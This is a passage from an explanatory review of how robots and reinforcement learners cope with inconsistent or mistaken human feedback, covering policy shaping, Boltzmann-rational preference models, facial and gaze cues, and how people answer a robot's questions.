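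To measure one teacher's inconsistency, a researcher has to show the same person the same behaviour twice. Cederborg and colleagues came close with their mirrored videos, but they changed the instructions about silence between the two viewings. They also compared the judgements by how well a learner played after training on them, and the learner's scores don't measure how often people contradict themselves.

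### The consistency model of policy shaping

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, the method in which each signal is correct with probability C. If an action has received D more positive than negative signals, the probability that the action is correct is

P(correct) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

This starts from a belief of 50% and assumes that each error is independent of the others.

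| Surplus of positive signals (D) | C = 0.6 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

A learner that assumes a teacher consistency of C = 0.8 assigns a 94% probability that an action is correct after two positive signals. If the teacher's true consistency is 0.6, that probability should be only 69%, so about three in ten of the actions rated at 94% are wrong.

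Only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative signals matters in this formula, so six positive and four negative signals give the same 0.94 as two positive signals alone. That follows from Bayes' rule if C really is 0.8. But a teacher who contradicts himself four times in ten probably has a consistency below 0.8, and the formula doesn't use those contradictions to revise C.

Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors occur between what the teacher means and what the learner receives. This describes slips well, but not a teacher who thinks the knife belongs in the dishwasher. If he praises the same mistake five times, a learner that assumes feedback is right 80% of the time (C = 0.8) becomes 99.9% sure that the wrong action is right, when it should be at most 80% sure. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone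 who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again, and they call the assumption that errors are independent an approximation.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that each state has only one correct action, so praise for one action counts against all the others. As a result, some disagreements between teachers look like errors. If one parent teaches the robot to carry plates round the left side of the table and the other teaches it to go round the right, the learner treats at least one parent as mistaken, even though both routes may be fine.

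Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, with feedback from a program that made random errors. When the true consistency was 0.8 and Advise assumed 0.55, it learned barely faster than with no feedback. When it assumed 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value. They recommend a slight overestimate, but warn that overestimating can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare. The recommendation is risky outside their simulation, because a learner that overestimates its teacher's consistency is slower to recover from a systematic mistake. Griffith and colleagues left estimating consistency during learning to future work. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, later used a neural network to learn from noisy feedback which actions are best when the states are continuous,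 and also tested it in simulation.

Even random errors slow learning considerably. Najar and colleagues simulated a robot that learned to sort objects from feedback alone. Without errors, 99% of the runs finished learning within 503 steps. This rose to 892 steps with 10% of the feedback wrong, and to 4,065 with 30% wrong. With 50% wrong, the robot never learned the task, because binary feedback carries no information when half of it is wrong. When the robot also received instructions, the figures fell to 103 steps without feedback errors, 142 with 10% wrong and 643 with 30% wrong.

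*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) describes a method that learned from feedback with up to 40% noise in three domains and significantly outperformed the methods it was compared with. The effect of 40% noise depends on where the errors fall. If they are random, the majority of 25 signals about the same action will be right about 85% of the time, and more signals would raise that figure. If the teacher is always wrong about the same 40% of actions, more feedback on those actions only reinforces the mistakes.

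### Boltzmann-rational choice

In Griffith and colleagues' model, a teacher is just as likely to misjudge a smashed cup as one that is a centimetre out of place. A different model of human error makes big mistakes rarer than small ones. In Boltzmann-rational choice, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

V(a) is the value of option a to the person choosing, and the sum runs over all the options b, including a. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random when β = 0, and the person almost always picks the best option when β is large. Suppose a teacher shows a robot where to put a cup, and three places are worth 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the teacher picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With β = 3, the probability of picking the best place rises to 95%.

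For a preference comparison between two pieces of behaviour, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

R is the total reward of each piece according to the reward function the learner is trying to estimate. With β = 1, the teacher has a 50% chance of choosing either piece when their rewards are equal. The chance of choosing the higher-reward piece is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. The learner searches for the reward function that makes the teacher's recorded choices most probable. RLHF commonly uses the same formula for pairs of answers.

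The formula fits errors made when two behaviours are nearly equally good and the teacher can't tell which is better, but not accidental key presses, which can happen however obvious the answer is. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 10, it predicts one wrong choice in about 22,000. If a teacher slips once in 20 choices, a few slips on obvious pairs can distort the estimated rewards a good deal, because the learner can fit them only by shrinking the estimated difference in reward.

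A systematic mistake is worse, because the formula always gives the better option at least a 50% chance of being chosen. If someone chooses the worse behaviour nine times out of ten, the learner cannot detect the error and, with β = 1, estimates that this behaviour is worth about 2.2 more than the other. Disagreements between people also disappear in the fit. If half the household firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, the choices split evenly and the learner infers that A and B are equally good, although nobody in the household thinks so. A teacher who switches from preferring A to preferring B halfway through the session produces the same even split.

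With more than two options, the formula can also go wrong because it ignores how similar they are. Suppose a robot can go left or right round a table, and both routes are equally good. The formula predicts that a person will choose each route 50% of the time. If we add a second left-hand route that differs from the first by a few centimetres, the formula predicts that the person will choose left two thirds of the time. A person who picks a side first would still choose left half the time.

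According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, models of human feedback in reinforcement learning usually assume that a person has fixed preferences and acts rationally with a constant amount of noise. Boltzmann-rational choice with a single β makes both assumptions. Giving each teacher a separate β would account for some people choosing more erratically than others, but the model would still treat a teacher's changing standard as erratic choice.

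### Errors that belong to particular situations

In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) set up a task in which people were likely to be wrong about one part and right about the rest. Twenty-eight people used a tablet to tell a robot which action to take next, such as going to an object, grasping it or moving to one of the boxes. The objects and the box labels were blue or orange, but the robot was supposed to sort by weight, which only it could measure, and nobody told the participants this. A larger share of their advice was wrong when they chose a box than when they told the robot to approach or grasp an object. Because the task was designed to produce this pattern, the result is little evidence of how common such misunderstandings are elsewhere. But a single consistency figure can mislead in a case like this,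 because a robot that applies the same C to all advice would either throw away good advice about grasping if C is low or accept bad advice about boxes if C is high.

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), tried to find out which feedback to ignore. Their algorithm, REPaIR, needs a programmed reward function that is known to be correct, such as 100 points for finishing the task and −1 for each step. The human feedback is there only to speed up learning. After each episode, REPaIR looks up the best total reward it has ever obtained in an episode in which it took that action in that state and received that feedback, and computes

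trust in praise = (best total for this action − lowest total on record) / (highest total on record − lowest total on record)

Both "on record" figures come from the same list of best totals. Trust in criticism is one minus trust in praise. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, ignores feedback with middling trust, and reverses feedback with very low trust, so praise becomes criticism. It can detect a teacher who is consistently wrong because it checks feedback against the task's own reward, not against the teacher's other signals.

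The formula can also reverse correct criticism of a small mistake in a good episode. In the simulated task, the robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, so the best possible total was 94, or 100 minus six steps. Suppose the lowest recorded total is −100, and in one successful episode the robot adds an object too many and takes it out again, which loses two points and leaves 92. A teacher who criticised the extra object would be right, but trust in that criticism would be 1 − 192/194, or about 0.01. In one of the configurations tested, REPaIR reversed any feedback with trust at or below 0.05.

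The researchers added REPaIR to three existing methods, including policy shaping, and varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0 to 100%. They compared each method with REPaIR to the same method without it, set to ten different levels of trust in the teacher. REPaIR matched or improved on policy shaping alone at most trust levels, whatever the quality of the feedback. The same was true for the two methods based on TAMER, except when feedback was perfect. In that case, adding REPaIR gave worse results than the method alone at half or more of the trust levels. The best results came from methods whose trust level matched the teacher's accuracy, so REPaIR is useful mainly when that accuracy is unknown.

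No people took part in these tests. In the test where a physical arm learned to grasp a cup, an object detector gave positive feedback when the gripper moved closer to the cup. The gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of the positions, so this feedback, too, was wrong in particular situations. The arm learned slightly better with REPaIR than with policy shaping alone at high trust, and much better than with policy shaping alone at low trust, but with five runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

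Scherf and colleagues used a similar check against the task's reward, and also scored advice for consistency and for signs of doubt, including slow answers. If eight of the last ten pieces of advice in a state named the same action, that action got a consistency score of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. An action named five times or fewer got 0. The robot used the lowest of the three scores as its level of trust in the advice.

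In a simulated maze with one square where the advice was wrong, the checks on reward and consistency worked if the wrong advice kept changing. If it was the same every time, they gave no advantage over a robot that trusted itself more as time went on, and both robots learned more slowly than one that got no advice. Yet the same two checks sped up learning when the researchers replayed the advice their participants had given in the colour task, even though people who sort by colour are perfectly consistent. This is probably because the robot's description of the situation included weight but not colour. A person who sent every blue object to the blue box would seem to recommend different boxes for objects of the same weight, so the apparent inconsistency came partly from the robot's lack of colour information.

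The third check, for doubt, shows only when a person is unsure. When participants got no feedback on their sorting, most of them went wrong in choosing boxes, yet they made these choices slightly faster than they gave other advice, with medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds. In another task, where they knew that weight mattered, they took 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 for familiar ones. A robot could use such a delay to detect guesses, but not confident mistakes.

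### Standards that move during teaching

A teacher's standard can change because the robot improves or because the teacher works out what he wants. Feedback can change in the first way when it depends on how well the robot has been behaving, and an algorithm that assumes each action has a fixed score can treat this feedback as inconsistent. In written comments on Hilpert and colleagues' videos of learning robots, some people compared the robot with its own past or expected behaviour ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), and others compared it with the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). Both comments could be true of the same push, so a teacher who switches between the two comparisons will praise it once and criticise it the next time without having changed his mind.

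Hilpert and colleagues, citing a study by Huang, Aronson and Short, say that teachers who see a robot make errors adapt their feedback to compensate for its flaws. If so, part of a teacher's recorded error rate is a response to the robot, and the same person would have a different rate with a better robot.

Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied the second kind of change in people who label data for machine learning, whose criteria evolve as they work. The criteria of people rating language-model answers can evolve too. Someone sorting pictures of rooms into tidy and untidy might not decide how to label a room with a neat pile of laundry until they see the third one. They can then go back and change the first two labels, but someone teaching a robot live can't revise earlier feedback unless the robot stores its earlier behaviour and asks about it again.

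The simplest response to a changing standard is to give recent feedback more weight, but this also gives more weight to the teacher's slips. Suppose a myopic Q-learner's estimate for an action has settled at 1. With a learning rate of α = 0.9, a single accidental −1 lowers the estimate to −0.8, and the learner drops a good action. With α = 0.1, the same slip lowers it only to 0.8, but if the teacher has changed his mind and now gives −1 every time, the estimate takes seven signals to fall below zero. No value of α is right for both cases, because one unexpected signal is not enough to distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

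*Pref-GUIDE*, from 2025, partly corrects for changing standards by turning scores into comparisons only within short stretches of time. If a teacher's scores for everything drop by ten points over a session, comparisons within a given minute hardly change. But this works only if the standard shifts equally for all behaviour. A teacher who values speed at first and later decides that care matters more will rank the same two behaviours differently in the first minute and the twentieth, and comparisons within each minute don't show which ranking the robot should keep.

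## Facial expressions, gaze and voice as unintended feedback

Keys and sliders produce feedback only while the teacher makes the effort to use them. But people also react to robots without intending to teach them, for example by frowning when a robot vacuum gets stuck under the sofa. These reactions are called implicit cues. A robot that could read them might keep learning after its teacher tires of pressing keys.

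Cui, Zhang and colleagues built a system that learns from facial reactions (*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2020). They expect a minute of these reactions to give a robot less information than a minute of deliberate feedback, so they propose using both.

### From a face to a reward

To train such a system, researchers need recordings of people reacting to events whose value to them is already known. Cui and colleagues had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive round a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay rose and fell with these earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers sometimes made the taxi head for roadblocks or parked cars to give the viewers something to react to.

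The system gets from a reaction to a change in behaviour in five steps:

1. A camera records the viewer's face at 30 frames per second.
2. A program called OpenFace measures the position of the head and the movement of particular facial muscles, such as those that raise the corners of the lips. A further calculation picks out nods and head shakes.
3. The system pairs each event with the video from that moment and shortly afterwards, since people take time to react.
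4. A neural network estimates how likely it is that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. It gets no information about what the taxi did, so researchers can try the same network on other tasks.
5. The learner updates its beliefs about what each kind of object is worth, and heads for the kind that now seems best.

There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object. In the last step, the learner updates the probability of each assignment:

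P(assignment | reaction) ∝ P(assignment) × P(the reward it gives this event | reaction)

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network estimates from the viewer's face that the event was worth +6 with a probability of 50%, −1 with 30% and −5 with 20%. If all assignments of these values to objects were equally likely before, the probability that passengers are the best kind of object rises from 33% to 50%. After five such readings it is 92%. As with repeated key presses, the 92% is right only if the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if, for example, the viewer laughed at every crash.

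### How far the readings beat chance

Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the viewers' faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Random guessing scores 0 on average. The best of the six averaged 0.57, or about 78% of pairs in the right order. The average for all six was 0.21, or about 60%, and one did worse than guessing.

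The network then ranked the objects using one recording of each viewer that the researchers had left out of training. It did significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024), although a p-value doesn't measure how much better. It had also trained on other recordings of the same 17 people.

In a live test with ten new people, the taxi changed its behaviour in response to their faces. In seven of the ten sessions, the learner ended up favouring passengers. Guessing among three kinds of object would do this well only about 2% of the time. But only three sessions left the learner nearly certain that passengers were best. The test was informal because the pandemic prevented normal experiments. The viewers were unpaid friends of the researchers, who watched at home and had no practice drive. Cui and colleagues suspect that these conditions made the results worse, though friends may also have watched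 more attentively than strangers would.

For the robot task, 14 of the original viewers watched an arm sort cans into a recycling bin. The researchers adapted the taxi network to score each of eight arm movements by how positive the viewers looked, then averaged the scores over all viewers. The resulting ranking correlated with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This shows some transfer to a new task, but the study didn't test transfer to new people. A household robot may also have only one person's face to read, so it couldn't average scores across viewers.

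The network's task was also easier than a real robot's would be, because it made predictions only for moments when the taxi had hit or picked up something. It did not have to detect whether anything worth reacting to had happened. When the researchers trained networks to predict other quantities at every step, including the advantage of the taxi's action, those networks did no better than predicting the average. It is therefore still unclear whether a facial reaction is more like a reward or a judgement of progress.

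### What a smile means

Earlier systems often treated a smile as positive feedback. Cui and colleagues found that smiles made up a large share of the viewers' gestures but had no strong link to either good or bad events. Frowns were associated with bad events and nods with good ones. The researchers therefore let the network learn from all the facial measurements together, without deciding in advance what a smile means.

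Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, studied people who were actually teaching. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, by performing it in front of a motion sensor. The robot then danced what it had learned. At some point, its program deliberately added three movements to the sequence for one limb or cut the sequence short. The teachers told the robot after each attempt whether it had been right, and two researchers counted their gestures from video. These are the average numbers of gestures per attempt at a limb's sequence:

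| Gesture | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Glance away from the robot | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Hayes and colleagues counted about twice as many smiles and nods when the robot danced incorrectly as when it danced correctly, although their discussion associates both with correct dancing. Some of the smiles may have been amusement, since some teachers seemed to find the first mistake funny and later ones less so. Some of the nods may have been for correct movements within a faulty sequence, because the researchers classed a whole sequence as incorrect if any part of it was. If these counts are typical, a robot that takes smiles for praise will often treat its mistakes as correct. Head shakes are a much clearer sign of a mistake, but at least 79% of the incorrect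 sequences drew none.

Hayes and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were significant because they had so few participants. One teacher produced about 22% of all the gestures, while three made hardly any. Another teacher frowned, sighed and closed their eyes during an attempt, then told the robot it had been correct. Hayes and colleagues suggest measuring personality and cultural background in future studies. Cui and colleagues suggest training the network further on data from the person who will use it. This might help if the person has an unusual smile, but it can't help much if their face hardly moves.

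### Reading people who are busy

The taxi viewers only watched, but someone working alongside a robot may be frowning at their own mistake, which makes their expressions harder to interpret. *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied this harder case online. Each of 194 people played Space Invaders twice, with a computer-controlled partner that came over to help either early in the game or only after finishing its own side. A webcam recorded the players, who afterwards said which partner was better. Of the players, 60% preferred late help, 26% preferred early help, and the rest had no preference.

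The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict this preference. They tested each model on one person after training it on the other 193. They measured performance with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and is 1 for perfect prediction. Always guessing "late" scored 0.25.

| Model | Survey answers only | Survey answers and nonverbal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
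| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The gain from nonverbal signals is small and may be partly luck, because the researchers report the best result for each combination and tried many more ways of feeding in the nonverbal data than the survey answers. The survey also asked how much people liked the partner and how annoying it was, and those answers reveal much of what the model is meant to predict. A robot that reads faces to avoid asking questions would not have those answers, and this comparison doesn't show how well it would do without them. Adding a record of what had happened in the game raised the best score to 0.60, which suggests that a model can interpret a face better when it also has data on what the person is reacting to.

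### Familiarity and company

Reactions also seem to fade as people get used to a robot. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two datasets for studying this. In the first, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a Nao robot and gave it feedback by pressing keys. The researchers added up the activity of all the measured facial muscles as a rough index of expressiveness. Players were more expressive when the robot came over to help in games 3 and 4 than in games 5 and 6, but the help had also changed, since in the last two games the robot came over only once, at the end. Within games 3 and 4, when the robot behaved the same way, players still reacted more strongly to its first visit than to its last.

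In the second dataset, a robot photographer took six pictures of each of 40 people, and told jokes or changed its pose before each one. People's expressiveness fell only slightly over the session, and it rose just before each photograph. They may just have been getting ready to smile for the camera, as the robot sometimes told them to. These sessions lasted an hour at most, so they can't show how strongly people would still react to a household robot after a month.

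*Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) describes a study that tried to remove the effect of novelty by first showing participants the robot arm doing a practice task without errors, so that they wouldn't react merely because it moved. The experimenter also stayed out of the room, because people give more social signals when an experimenter is present. Candon and colleagues likewise cite evidence that people react less to a robot when no one else is there. A person living alone may therefore show less expression than a model trained on people in company would predict.

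### Voice and gaze

In Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues' *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2009), people talked to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. Without a script or any prompting, they used intensely emotional voices, and they spoke before the dinosaur had finished an action. What they said and how they said it also varied with how well it had been doing. A system that gave each tone of voice a fixed reward would therefore have the same problem as TAMER with feedback that depends on past behaviour. Voice is also only partly unintended, because someone who shouts "no" presumably wants to stop the robot, even if they don't plan how alarmed they sound.

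A teacher's gaze during a demonstration can show what the demonstration is about, though it gives little indication of whether the robot is doing well. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019), Saran, Thomaz and colleagues had 20 people wear eye-tracking glasses while they taught a robot to pour pasta and to put down a ladle. The teachers demonstrated each task both with their own hands, in view of the robot's camera, and by moving the robot's arm. Because of technical problems with the eye tracker, the data were usable for only 16 teachers per task.

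When people poured with their own hands, they looked at the object relevant to the current step at least 70% of the time. When they moved the robot's arm, they kept glancing at the gripper and made 12 times as many gaze shifts between objects, partly because these demonstrations took much longer.

In the ladle task, the researchers told people to put the ladle either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate. The bowl and plate stood side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot, and the robot couldn't infer from the ladle's final position which object mattered. On average, people looked longer at the object named in their instruction. Saran and colleagues added gaze data to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Their version lowers the probability of any reward function that gives more weight to an object the teacher looked at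 less.

They then tested the learned rule in 100 simulated layouts with the bowl and plate in new places, measuring the robot's loss against the best possible placement. With five demonstrations by hand, gaze reduced the loss from 0.678 to 0.046 for the bowl instruction and from 0.036 to 0.021 for the plate. The paper reports the average of these two reductions, 67%, but nearly all the absolute gain came from the bowl. Gaze was less useful for labelling the steps of the pouring task, where it raised accuracy by about six percentage points in one of four comparisons and by about one point or less in the others.

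A person's actions in a shared task can also be unintended feedback. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* by Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a person assembles a pizza while a robot passes the ingredients. The method assumes that the same preferences guide the person's actions and what they want from the robot. If the person adds mushrooms, the method treats this as a Boltzmann-rational choice of mushrooms over everything else they could have done then. The person also gives explicit feedback by pressing buttons. In simulation, combining actions with button presses improved the robot's estimates of people's preferences, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. An action is easier to interpret than a smile because the robot knows what the alternatives were, but the method will still misinterpret the action if someone picks up the wrong ingredient by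 accident.

### Consent and privacy

In all these studies of facial reactions, fully informing participants could make their reactions less natural. Hayes and colleagues told participants that the study was about how well people can teach a robot, and revealed its real purpose afterwards. Cui and colleagues told viewers that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not how the recordings would be used, and debriefed everyone at the end. Participants in the REACT studies agreed to have their data shared. The Space Invaders dataset includes raw images of their faces, while the photography dataset contains only measurements taken from the video.

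Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use such a system without consent, for example to infer people's beliefs from their reactions to political messages and make the messages more persuasive. They also warn that the system may work less well for groups that are rare in the training data, and their own viewers were all between 18 and 28. Candon and colleagues, in the online study, say that people should know what an agent can read from them. But someone who knows that a robot learns from their face can frown on purpose. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot in a busy corridor, where one person's deliberate reactions could teach it to get in everyone else's way. The accuracy they report comes from people who had not been told that a robot would learn from their faces, and it may not hold for people who know this.

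## How people answer a robot's questions

A robot can ask its teacher questions as well as learn from key presses and frowns. In active learning, the robot chooses what to ask, usually the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. This should take fewer answers than waiting for the teacher to come up with the right examples, but it works only if people are able and willing to answer.

### When the best question is too hard

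Suppose a robot arm is learning how high above the table to carry a cup of coffee. It starts by assigning equal probability to 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres as the teacher's ideal height. It can show the teacher any two of three movements, at 24, 26 and 45 centimetres, and ask which is better. The better movement is the one closer to the teacher's ideal.

If teachers never made mistakes, the robot should ask them to compare 24 cm with 26 cm, because either answer would rule out two of the four heights. Comparing 26 cm with 45 cm would usually rule out only one, because a teacher with an ideal of 10, 20 or 30 cm prefers 26 cm. But hardly anyone can see a difference of two centimetres. Suppose people choose the better movement 55% of the time when the two are nearly identical and 95% of the time when they are clearly different.

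*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) takes such errors into account. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) scores each question by its information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | what the teacher wants)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the teacher wanted. This remaining uncertainty is high when the teacher finds the question hard.

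| Movements compared | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Teacher's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 26 cm | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 26 and 45 cm | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

If the teacher prefers 24 to 26, the probability that the ideal is 10 or 20 rises only from 50% to 55%. If the teacher prefers 45 to 26, the probability that the ideal is 40 rises from 25% to 86%.

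A robot that considered only its own uncertainty would still ask about 24 and 26. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes this problem in an older method, volume removal, which favours questions whose answers are equally likely. In one example, volume removal selects two almost identical movements, while information gain selects two that are easy to tell apart. But information gain still depends on a realistic estimate of how often people make mistakes. If the robot assumed that people were right 95% of the time about both pairs, the nearly identical pair would score 0.71 and be chosen again.

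The robot could also let the teacher answer "about equal". For 24 and 26, this answer would be honest but uninformative, since people with any of the four ideals might give it. For 26 and 45, it would suggest an ideal of 30 or 40, because someone who wanted 10 or 20 would see a big difference. Some teachers may say "about equal" when they mean "I don't know" or "I don't care". Forcing them to choose doesn't solve this, because the robot then records a guess as a preference.

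### Asking constantly, selectively or by invitation

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested whether a robot benefits from active learning when ordinary people answer its questions. Researchers had mostly measured those benefits with a program supplying the answers. Simon, a robot with a head and two arms, learned concepts made of two paper shapes, one above the other. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. The 24 shapes on the table could form 552 pairs, of which 16 were houses.

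Simon kept the rules that best fitted the teacher's examples, and asked about the new pairs on which those rules were most evenly split. If eight rules remained and four of them classed a pair as a house, either answer would eliminate half of the rules.

Twenty-four people taught Simon in four modes:

- Silent: Simon never asked anything.
- Constant: it asked after every example the teacher labelled.
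- Selective: it asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of all possible pairs could teach it nothing.
- By invitation: it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Only six of the 24 participants taught the silent robot exactly the right concept. When Simon asked questions, it became significantly more accurate and needed fewer labelled examples, and the three asking modes did not differ significantly. However, everyone taught the silent robot first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Each mode was also used to teach a different concept, and many participants found some concepts harder than others.

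Questions didn't make the sessions significantly shorter. Teachers tended to overestimate how much the silent robot had learned, which can make them stop too early. When the robot asked questions, they kept teaching after it had learned the concept.

After each session, participants rated who had controlled the learning, from 1 for themselves to 7 for Simon. The average for constant questions was 4.46, close to equal control, but participants rated their own control significantly lower than in any other mode. Some felt bombarded by the questions. One found this mode easy "because I didn't have to think". Cakmak and colleagues would not count that as purely an advantage, because a teacher who lets the robot take over may stop keeping track of what it has learned.

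When participants had to choose between selective questions and questions by invitation, two thirds chose invitation. Those who preferred selective questions liked having less to do. The survey identified the two sessions by their concepts, "alien" and "ice cream", so some people may have been choosing the concept they enjoyed more. With invitation, teachers can also forget to invite questions, and the robot then learns as it would without asking any.

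A robot can also weigh each interruption against the risk of a mistake. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused* describes a Brown University system that combines people's words and gestures to work out which object they want, and asks only when it needs to. When the objects were close together and easy to confuse, the system was significantly faster than a version that always asked and significantly more accurate than one that never did. When the objects were far apart, asking questions made no significant difference to accuracy. In this task, a wrong guess only means fetching the wrong object, so a robot handling something fragile should probably ask more often.

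### Labels, demonstrations and features

The kind of question a robot asks matters, as does its timing. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three kinds of query. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was correct. In a demonstration query, the robot sets up a situation and asks the teacher to show it what to do next. In a feature query, the robot asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether a bottle has to be upright at the start.

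The researchers first studied what people ask when they are learning a task themselves. Twelve people watched videos of four abstract tasks, such as stacking coloured circles the way one would make a sandwich, and each asked an experimenter about 41 questions. On average, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Most of the questions (81%) were yes/no questions, and people often pointed at an object or acted out the movement they were asking about.

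The low share of demonstration queries may partly reflect the set-up. Participants could replay the videos whenever they liked, so they had less reason to ask for another demonstration. They also had to ask at least three questions per task and knew that robot designers would use those questions as a model. In *Asking useful questions*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis tested a similar hypothesis, that people often prefer richer questions to label queries, by having people write their own questions in a game.

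Cakmak and Thomaz then had 18 people teach Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour soda. Simon asked two label queries about the cereal, two demonstration queries about the salt and two feature queries about the soda. Thirteen of the 18 thought the feature queries were the smartest, and 11 thought the demonstration queries were the least smart. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer, although the three kinds did not differ significantly in ease. The questions were scripted and each kind always went with the same task, so people could have preferred the feature queries partly because of the two questions Simon asked.

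Label queries took the least time to answer, but asking them was slow because Simon had to perform the whole movement first. These are the average times in seconds, with the totals added:

| Kind of query | Robot asks | Person answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

A few participants didn't understand the feature queries until the experimenter repeated them. Excluding those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds, not much longer than for a label query.

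Answers differ in what the robot can learn from them as well as in how long they take. The robot learns from a "no" to a label query that something in the movement was wrong, but not what. If Simon tips the cereal box too early, it can't tell from a "no" whether the timing, the height or the direction was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot perform one part of the movement at a time and ask after each. A "yes" can be more useful than another demonstration. One of Simon's label queries showed a good way to pour that no participant had demonstrated, probably because it was hard to move the robot's arm through those positions by hand.

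Feature queries avoid the problem of locating the mistake, but a yes/no answer can leave out a condition. Simon asked whether it could pour soda at different heights, and one participant said afterwards that the true answer was "it depended". Another answered yes to a question but explained in the survey that the method would work only with a full box of cereal. Participants could answer in any words they liked, but 17 of the 18 answered label queries with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for feature queries. Some didn't trust the robot to understand anything more.

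This makes an unqualified "yes" weaker evidence than it seems. A robot that hears "yes" about one full box may apply the method to every box and spill the cereal from a half-empty one. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend accepting "sometimes" as an answer, which would help, but people would have to know that the robot can use it. *Analyzing the Impact of Different Feature Queries in Active Learning for Social Robots* compares yes/no questions with free-speech answers and feature rankings. People taught a robot to recognise human poses, and the robot then used their answers to filter out features that didn't matter.

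### Giving context without suggesting the answer

A person may also answer wrongly because the question leaves out something only the robot can see. Cakmak and Thomaz cite work by Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso on how extra information in a robot's question can make people's answers more accurate. Rosenthal and colleagues considered four kinds: the context, the robot's guess, its uncertainty, and its sensor data. A robot that asks "Where am I?" could add that it has just passed the lifts, thinks it is outside room 12, is not sure, and can't read the sign on the door.

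In two studies, an experimenter secretly controlled a robot that asked people questions. In one, a toy robot asked about the shapes of building blocks, and in the other, a mobile robot asked about its location. The same combination of information, included with the robot's questions, improved the accuracy of people's answers most in both studies. It also improved accuracy more than the combination that experts on human-robot interaction had predicted would be best, so designers probably shouldn't rely on their own intuitions about what to include.

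*Ask The Right Question* (2012), a personal blog post about this research, reports that people answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem to notice that it was uncertain. Expressing uncertainty would then be an easy way for a robot to get better answers, but the post gives no figures, so it is weak evidence.

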